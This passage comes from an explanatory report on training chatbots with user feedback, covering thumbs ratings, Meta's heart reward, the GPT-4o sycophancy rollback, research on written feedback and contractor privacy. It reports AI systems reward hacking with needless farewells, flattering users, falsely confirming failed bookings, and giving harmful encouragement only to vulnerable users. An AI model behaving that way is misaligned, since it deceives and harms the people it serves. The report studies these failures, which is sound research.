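KTO did much better than DPO on two of the tests, even with half the data. But DPO hardly improved on the starting model, so that run may have been unusually weak. The gap was smaller on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. GPT-4 picked the KTO model's answers over the dataset's own good answers 65% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO and 63% for KTO with one response per prompt. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

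These results show that a developer can train a model well using single marks of good or bad. They don't show that users' thumbs are good training data, because the researchers made the marks from comparisons. Users choose which responses to rate and which to skip, and nobody made that choice for these marks.

### Recognising the request instead of judging the answer

People give more thumbs-up for some kinds of request than for others, whatever the quality of the answers. Suppose a company collects 1,000 thumbs ratings on role-play and 1,000 on image requests:

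| Request | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 900 | 100 |
| Image | 500 | 500 |

A reward model that could only tell the two kinds of request apart would predict 90% for every role-play response and 50% for every image. Both predictions would be right on average. If a developer drew one thumbs-up response and one thumbs-down response at random, the model would score the thumbs-up response higher 74% of the time, counting ties as half. But it would be useless for training, because it would give a superb image and a ruined one the same score.

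Tests on split pairs can't reveal this problem. Every pair contains one chosen and one rejected response, so about half the labels are good for every kind of request. Meta's test of single labels and most of the KTO experiments have this limitation.

On its own, the shortcut wastes the data but does no harm, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which one training favours. It does harm when a response can imitate a more popular kind of conversation. For example, a chatbot asked for a company logo can answer in the warm, playful style of role-play, and the reward model may then give the response a higher score, even though the request is still for a logo.

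A five-star scale wouldn't remove the shortcut. If role-play averaged 4.6 stars and images 3.2, a reward model could learn those averages just as easily. A choice between two responses is also binary, but it removes the shortcut because both responses answer the same request. A company that only has ratings of individual responses could compare each rating with the average for that kind of request.

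### Hearts on Meta AI

Before choosing hearts, Han and colleagues checked which reactions were correlated with people returning to Meta AI in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses with a heart on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The researchers adjusted for first-day usage, but people who already liked the chatbot would probably both leave more hearts and return more often. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a chatbot that earns more hearts will keep more users.

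They then trained the reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Hearts are so rare that the researchers over-sampled them until they made up 10% of the data. On new conversations, the reward model scored 0.85 on the test described above. With the invented numbers, a model that recognised only the request would score 0.74. Part of the reward model's score may well come from recognising the kind of conversation, because people left hearts mostly in chats about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

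But the reward model had clearly learned something about responses too. The researchers ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average chance of a heart that the reward model predicted for each version with the change in hearts when that version had gone live. The correlation was 0.95. Since the prompts were identical, the differences in predictions must have come from the answers. The reward model had mainly learned about tone. It gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages and farewells, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

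Meta trained the chat model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on a combination of the heart reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Paid annotators had supplied the data for the helpfulness and safety rewards by choosing between pairs of responses. Over roughly 10,000 steps, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest combined reward. Meta trained three versions, with hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and kept the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. It then gave each version to a random group of users for at least a million prompts.

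| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (about 19% to 37%). The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. Even the larger gain was fewer than 300 extra hearts per million responses, so these tests provide little evidence of what users thought of the 99.9% of responses that received no heart.

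Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If Meta had added 10 to every score, the 16% would have become about 2%. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are more meaningful. On the usual Bradley–Terry scale, they imply that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% and 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but Meta accepted it in exchange for a signal that mostly reflects tone.

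The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed almost the same length. The biggest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also started to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the larger weight said goodbye every time.

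People often leave a heart when they finish a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the chat model learned to write them, which is a simple case of reward hacking. But this doesn't explain most of the 28% increase in hearts. If every extra "bye" had doubled the chance of a heart, the increase would have been only about 2%, so the change in tone probably mattered far more.

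Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their responses. The study counted clarifying questions together with generic ones like "How can I help you further?". Many users would be glad to lose the generic ones, but a chatbot that stops asking clarifying questions will misunderstand more requests.

A five-point scale would probably have produced much the same chatbot. Someone who adds a heart to a kind farewell would give it five stars, so the reward model would still learn that farewells score well. Users can't object to an unwanted goodbye with a heart, but they could with either a low star rating or a thumbs-down. Who gave the feedback mattered more than how many options they had. The helpfulness reward also came from binary judgements, but it counteracted the changes that the hearts encouraged because trained annotators were judging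 which response was more useful.

Meta addressed this by using the smaller weight. "Bye" still became more common, but the researchers saw no repeated farewells. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, so that being charming couldn't make up for being unhelpful.

### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on thumbs

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different team at Meta, reached a more cautious conclusion in *CharacterFlywheel*. They describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They aimed to increase engagement, measured by how many people chatted and how much. The main reward came from annotators' choices between pairs of responses. The team also trained user signal models to predict five reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down,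 a written comment, and whether the user carried on chatting within ten minutes.

In a small study, predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation agreed well with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made user signal models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The last column below is an inference from how each bias arises.

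| Bias | What happens | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model learns to favour long answers over questions | Sharing credit for a thumbs-up with earlier turns |
| Ending bias | Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common | Comparing farewells only with other farewells |
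| Uneven ratios | Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative marks from others, such as image generation | Comparing responses to the same request |
| Confounding context | The reward model picks up how happy the user already was, not how good the last response is | Showing two responses at the same point in a chat |

None of these biases comes from having only two options. A user who doesn't rate a clarifying question with a thumb wouldn't rate it with stars either, and a user in a good mood would give more stars to whatever response came next. Two of the suggested remedies need a second response, but users would only have to choose the one they prefer.

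Nie and colleagues give a second reason for caution, the failure of version 12. When it went live, the number of people engaging hardly changed (+0.05%) and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9%. Most other versions had raised both. Yet the reward model had scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from the company's internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that training had led the chat model to produce responses for which the reward model's scores were unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

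Version 12 is weak evidence against thumbs in particular, because the researchers describe it as overfitting to a reward model, and they trained their main reward models on annotators' choices. It does show that a reward model's scores for a chat model can keep rising while users lose interest, which could happen with labels of any kind. Finer labels might have made the reward model a little more accurate, but its scores would still have meant little beyond some limit.

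The team kept two of the five user signal models, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, and used them only to help rank candidate responses. The chat model writes several responses to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it passes a threshold. This limits how much misleading scores can harm the model, because they only affect the choice among responses that existing models write.

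Ranking alone doesn't make training safe, though. The chatbot that kept saying goodbye also learned from the best of four responses, over thousands of steps. If a slightly warmer response wins each time, the next four start out slightly warmer. The approach in *CharacterFlywheel* is probably safer mainly because it relies mostly on annotators' choices, and because the team tests each new version with users before continuing.

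Reward models don't cause every drift in style either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't affect the score. Over 120 steps of training, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Finding out whether thumbs caused a change in a chatbot therefore requires comparing it with a version trained without them. Meta had such a comparison for hearts, but OpenAI has not published one for its best-known failure.

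### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

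The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

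Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Suppose also that the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher.

| Change | Candid answer's lead on the primary reward | Flattering answer's lead from thumbs | Answer that training favours |
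|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | Candid |
| Thumbs added with a weight of 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | Candid |
| A different change halves the primary lead | 0.5 | 0 | Candid |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.75 | Flattering |

In this example, a developer who tested each change separately would see no problem, and naming either change as the sole cause would be misleading. OpenAI hasn't published results for a version without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the real shift that reward caused.

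It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs was. In its later account, OpenAI calls the thumbs reward "additional", and some readers concluded that the company had never trained on thumbs before. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published first, lists thumbs among the signals the company generally uses to teach its models, and describes the mistake in this update as focusing too much on short-term feedback. Perhaps thumbs had previously entered training in another form, such as a dataset of comparisons, and only the separate reward was new.

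The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the update, but a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so the result was weak evidence that its answers were any better.

OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were worried about its change in tone. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

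Star ratings might have given a slightly earlier warning. A user who found the new version pleasant but a little gushing could have dropped from five stars to four, whereas they would have given both versions a thumbs-up. But stars would not have helped with the users who enjoyed the flattery, whose ratings encourage it. A related problem appeared in the Microsoft Research experiment with planning panels, where people rated the tool that improved their work lower on a five-point scale.

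People also rate sycophancy highly when they can give more detailed feedback than a thumbs up or down. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed the actions of users seeking advice 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. It also reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, in one of which people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Participants judged the sycophantic responses to be better in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If people sincerely believe the flattering answer is better, a finer rating scale won't correct for that.

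OpenAI later wrote, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It didn't explain what had changed or say whether thumbs are still a reward. It did say that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

Return visits are a better measure than thumbs in one respect, because a user who follows bad advice may learn it was bad before deciding whether to return. But people also return to things that flatter them, as participants in the sycophancy experiments said they would, so a company that trained on return visits would still be training on users' approval, measured later.

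### Training on simulated thumbs

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account what effect thumbs ratings have on their own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied that question before the GPT-4o update in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and other language models scored how satisfied those users would be. The researchers trained the chat model on the results with KTO, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

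The experiments used four kinds of conversation in which harmful answers could earn good feedback. Some users had a problem such as drinking or gambling and wanted encouragement to continue. Others were unsure whether to try something risky, some asked political questions, and some wanted to book something when the booking tool was broken. Within a few cycles, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence, leave out the risks of a bad decision, agree with extreme political views, and tell people that failed bookings had succeeded.

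The researchers had written the simulated users to reward such answers. In their most realistic test, they made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations vulnerable in this way, describing them to the chatbot as gullible or dependent on it. The rest gave sensible feedback. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and good advice to everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour would probably have missed this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

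In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot neglects a minority because it can't identify its members. But a chatbot that remembers its users can tell them apart, and training on their approval then teaches it to give each person whatever that person will reward. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the chatbot usually has no information about them.

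The experiment also suggests that finer ratings would not have helped. The simulated feedback was numerical, and the researchers added up the scores in each conversation. They labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad, discarded the rest, and used these binary labels for training. The vulnerable users gave high scores to harmful answers, so training on the exact scores would have rewarded those answers too.

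As a safeguard, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In one version, it rated harm from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no, and the researchers removed anything above 2. The finer scale helped somewhat, but no version of the filter was best in every setting, and all of them left some harmful behaviour. Mixing in safety data helped less still in the therapy-like conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

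Real users are less extreme than these simulated ones, and nobody knows how many would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink. The result with the broken booking tool doesn't depend on extreme users, because a false confirmation can fool anyone when the error message is hidden. With the filter, the chatbot mostly stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A finer rating scale would not expose a false confirmation, because a traveller who believes the flight is booked will give five stars as readily as a thumbs-up. The company would learn more by checking the booking system or by asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the day of the flight.

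## Can users' words supply what their clicks omit?

People who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down often tell a chatbot what is wrong with its answer, because they want a better one. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a scientist and replies to the draft with "shorter, and the date is wrong". A thumbs-down would have told the company only that the draft was bad. From the reply, the company learns that the draft is too long and contains a wrong date. It still doesn't learn the correct date or how much each fault matters to the user.

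### From a reply to a training pair

Developers can't put a reply like this straight into the Bradley–Terry loss or DPO, which need a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They usually convert it in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and looks for messages that react to the previous answer. "Now translate it into French" may be only a new request.
2. The language model classifies the reaction, for example as praise, a correction or a repeated request.
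3. A language model writes a new answer to the original request, using the user's comment. Here it would shorten the biography and look again at the date.
4. The developer trains on the pair, with the new answer as the chosen response and the old one as the rejected response.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied these steps to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used GPT-4 to detect nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, it found satisfaction in 5,447 and dissatisfaction in 13,582, about 12.8% in total. GPT-4 then summarised what each user wanted and generated a new answer with that summary as an instruction. Because some users want harmful things, the researchers also added an instruction to keep the answer safe.

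The rewriting step depends on a capable model. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs against the users' stated wishes. More than 70% of GPT-4's new answers fitted those wishes better than the rejected answers did, compared with only about half of the new answers from three smaller models. The researchers discarded the smaller models' failures. They report that models trained on the resulting pairs did better on standard benchmarks and on a test based on users' own wishes.

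### How often do people comment?

Two later projects also used WildChat. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions, and Jin, Xu and colleagues (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025) trained chat models at Meta. Their estimates of how often people give feedback differ widely from each other and from Nam and colleagues' figure for Google's coding assistant.

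| Research | What counted as feedback | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | 12.8% of multi-turn conversations |
| Peng and colleagues | Explicit praise or complaint | 18% of follow-up messages |
| Jin and colleagues | A new attempt at the same request, with a correction or extra detail | 36% of follow-up messages |
| Nam and colleagues | Positive or negative sentiment | 8% of all turns |

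Much of the variation comes from different definitions of feedback. Someone who adds a detail to their request may be correcting the chatbot or just have thought of something else, and Jin and colleagues count both. Comments also accumulate in long conversations. By their count, 83% of users' messages in WildChat after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback.

Across the projects, praise makes up only about 1% of messages. The feedback in users' words is therefore mostly complaints, whereas a heart can only be praise. Developers learn from a complaint what to avoid, so most of these methods need a rewritten answer to train towards.

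Nam and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate the sentiment of each user message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and treated the rating as a judgment of the preceding answer. The method requires a second message from the user, so it could assess about 67% of conversations. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 13 times as many turns as had a thumbs rating.

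Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The match rate was 85% for negative labels, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive. The method called about 75% of all turns neutral, so if the sample was typical, it missed more opinions than it found. It had also mistaken pasted error messages for user anger until the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from computer output.

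Sentiment scores recover some of the intensity that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down omits, since "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" is stronger than "try again". But they discard the content of the complaint, so "the date is wrong" and "the tone is wrong" could get the same score. Nam and colleagues recommend the method mainly for finding conversations worth a closer look, which seems right given its accuracy.

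A reward model can learn something from users' words that Meta's model did not learn from hearts. Peng and colleagues had a language model sort users' written reactions into four grades, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained reward models on about 186,000 of them. Their larger model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more attractive wrong one. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, Peng's model scored 86.0%, worse than most of the eight. Meta's model, trained on hearts, had mainly learned about tone, so the RM-Bench result suggests that people complain about errors more than they leave hearts for accuracy.

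### Does the content add anything to the verdict?

Users who complain about an answer usually also give some detail, such as what was wrong with it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether this detail adds anything for training beyond the fact that the user disliked the answer. They used conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a dataset collected on the site now called Arena.

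The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of replacements for answers that had drawn a complaint. For one kind, they gave it only the user's request. For the other, they also gave it the original answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. They tested the fine-tuned models on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench, with GPT-4 scoring the answers.

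| Conversations and model | MTBench, request only | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the content of users' feedback improved results on MTBench in three of four cases and worsened them on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that people on WildBench state what they want explicitly, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow their instructions less closely.

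Other reasons are plausible. GPT-4o-mini was poor at detecting feedback. In conversations that the researchers had labelled in full, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. The model that saw the complaint also saw the old answer, so the comparison changed two things at once. That model may have kept some of the older chatbot's faults when it could have written a better answer from scratch.

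Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the content of user feedback is useful and that automatic judges fail to notice its usefulness. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers after getting different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

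| Feedback given | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This is the most direct measurement of what words add to a binary verdict. Marking the answer wrong, with no explanation, gave both models about a third of the benefit of full feedback. The rest came from explaining where the error was and how to fix it. The weaker model gained much more, probably because it could find fewer of the errors by itself.

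The researchers then took the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with full feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the fixed and unfixed answers. It chose the fixed one just 55% of the time. On complaints from real users the figure was 34%, which is less reliable because the automatic check of whether an answer was fixed agreed only weakly with human checkers on those complaints.

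A judge with this weakness would undervalue feedback, and Liu and colleagues relied on such judges. In their direct comparison, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. But GPT-4 judged both of their benchmarks, so this weakness doesn't easily explain why the feedback's content helped on one and hurt on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only revision, with feedback that was always correct, and didn't train a model on the improved answers.

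Jin and colleagues got a small improvement from training a model on answers revised using users' feedback. Llama 3.1 8B revised its own answers using users' follow-up messages, and the researchers then trained it with DPO on the original and revised versions. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the model revising its answers without seeing the feedback. Including the feedback raised the win rate by 5.7 points on a test in which the judge was shown the user's past conversations, but by only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, which are not tailored to a particular user.

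That pattern makes the two training studies easier to reconcile. Many follow-up comments are about what the user personally wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify real complaints, and it labeled only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a chatbot that learned to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse. Training on such comments should help most on a test that takes account of the user, and could lower scores on a benchmark that rewards doing exactly what the prompt asks.

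The methods differed too. Jin and colleagues discarded pairs in which a reward model scored the new answer below the old one, then filtered for overall quality. With these filters, training on users' feedback improved the starting model by about 23 points on one kind of test and about 18 on the other, compared with only about 3 on either without them. A developer who collects follow-ups without filtering them should therefore expect little improvement. Jin and colleagues also trained on both answers in each pair, which worked better in their experiments than training only on the new answers, as Liu and colleagues did.

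### Skipping the rewrite

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the detection, classification and rewriting steps altogether. They use the fact that a chat model can usually answer better once it has seen the user's next message. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer, they compute

push = log(probability after seeing the reply ÷ probability before)

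A negative push makes a token less likely, and a positive one makes it more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for YES or NO only, the chatbot answers YES and adds a full sentence, and the user objects. Given the objection, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them and leaves the YES alone. If the chatbot gave one of those words a probability of 20% before the objection and 5% after it, the push would be −1.4.

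A thumbs-down applies to the whole answer, so it would have discouraged the YES as well. This method in effect gives each word its own mark, without any extra work from the user. If the user's next message is about something else, the pushes are close to zero, which greatly reduces the need for the detection step.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains were smaller and it lost 0.6 points on the hard questions. These changes are small, but they fit the earlier results that the choice of conversations matters and that users' replies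 help more with following instructions than with difficult problems.

### Marks, critiques and rubrics

Companies can also ask for detailed feedback instead of looking for it in conversations. They can ask people to mark the faulty part of an answer, explain what is wrong with it, or grade several qualities separately.

Annotators were already marking parts of answers in 2023. PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions from that year, included their judgements of whether each step was correct. Marks like these show where an answer went wrong, so training needn't penalise nine good steps because the tenth was bad. But the annotator has to follow the whole solution, which takes more time and skill than picking the better of two solutions.

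Jin and colleagues used 10,000 of the faulty solutions to simulate users who point to an error without correcting it, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Llama 3.1 8B revised the solutions and trained on the pairs. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, with gains on science questions that the training data didn't cover. But the researchers report no comparison with users who said only that the solution was wrong, so we can't tell how much the location of the error contributed. Real users would also sometimes point to the wrong step.

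In a written critique, users can explain the reason for their rating and how to fix the response. In the experiment with planted errors, adding the fix raised the stronger model's score by another 3 points and the weaker model's by another 15. But writing a critique takes effort, and few users will do it. The writer also needs to know the answer, and a user may notice that a date looks wrong without knowing the right one.

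Critiques are hard to use directly as a reward because they aren't numbers. *WildFeedback* turns them into checklists of what the user asked for, which GPT-4 uses to compare two answers. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often rated a plain answer above one that followed the user's wishes. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) similarly has a model rewrite users' comments as clear instructions, then uses another prompt to judge answers against them. For example, "Shorter, and the date is wrong" might become "keep the biography brief" and "check every date".

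A checklist is a simple rubric, and it shows which quality decided the verdict, which a click leaves out. But people who used the checklists to compare answers still agreed with one another only 63% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 57% of the time.

Developers can also write the criteria themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned to ask users for missing information in customer-service tasks, then started asking needless questions everywhere else. Its developers added two graders to the reward learned from preferences. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. They weighted each penalty by how often the grader's flags had agreed with human labels, then multiplied the preference reward by the weighted penalties. According to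 the report, the model then asked fewer needless questions.

Separate graders let a developer correct one habit without collecting a new set of preferences. But someone has to notice the habit first, then check that the grader detects it. Both graders here discourage questions, so a poorly chosen weight could produce a chatbot that guesses when it should ask one.

### Thanks for nothing

Users' words are easier to misread than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because people are polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do shopping tasks for simulated users by day and trained them every night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the users. A second small model selected those attempts based on the users' reactions. One version of this second model classified remarks like "thank you so much for trying" as approval. In three of five runs with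 that version, the shopping model trained on failed attempts on the first night and collapsed.

Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks. This kind of error comes from misreading users' words, and a system that reads them better can reduce it.

In a second set of tasks, simulated customers asked for changes they had no way of checking, and a better reader of their reactions couldn't help. It interpreted the reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. The travellers with false booking confirmations had the same problem.

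People also complain about answers that were right. Peng and colleagues found that some users objected when a chatbot properly refused a dangerous request. To address this, the researchers corrected only 572 of about 186,000 labels. Their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal 90% of the time with the corrections and 29% without them. But on harmless requests, the corrections reduced how often it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal from 97% to 72%, a drop the researchers don't dwell on.

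Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a chatbot for doing what it should have refused to do. Users can explain themselves more fully in text than with a click, but their words still reflect what they approve of at the time.

### Users who say nothing

About a third of the conversations in the Google study contained only one message from the user, so there was no reply to analyse. Presumably some of those developers had what they needed and others had given up. A company that learns from replies therefore gets data mostly from people who thought the conversation was worth continuing.

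Recording behaviour could fill part of this gap. Chang and colleagues built their reward model from mouse and eye movements because everyone who reads an answer produces them. They had 1,336 exchanges from 59 paid workers, who knew they were in a study. Few chatbot users would expect a company to track their eyes, and the records would still not show that a date in an answer was wrong.

### Who reads the conversations?

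A click means something by itself, but a company can't learn much from a comment like "the date is wrong" without the conversation around it. To use such comments, the company has to keep and process those conversations, including anything users revealed about their health, work or family.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported in September that OpenAI was also hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, rate the replies and write critiques of them. Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. The American public radio station WKNO covered the story in November in *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026).

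Reviewers are better placed than users to mark down flattery because they weren't the ones being flattered, and they can explain why they marked it down. They also work on real requests, unlike annotators who make up their own. But they need context to judge a reply, and that is the sensitive part of the conversation.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first. It acknowledges that some gets through and warns that its filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and roughly where they live.

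Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats. When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users about human review, the company didn't answer until after the story came out, when it pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that European law requires more. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. By that standard, a company that removes usernames must still tell users. Anthropic says it uses human review only for users who have switched the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

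Automated methods reduce the number of people who read conversations, but the text still enters the training data, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model could leak it. Kongsilp's approach would train a small model on the user's own device, so conversations wouldn't be sent to a company. It isn't ready to replace central training, because even with the careful reader, the models' early gains faded, and by day 60 the models did no better than those that had judged their own work.
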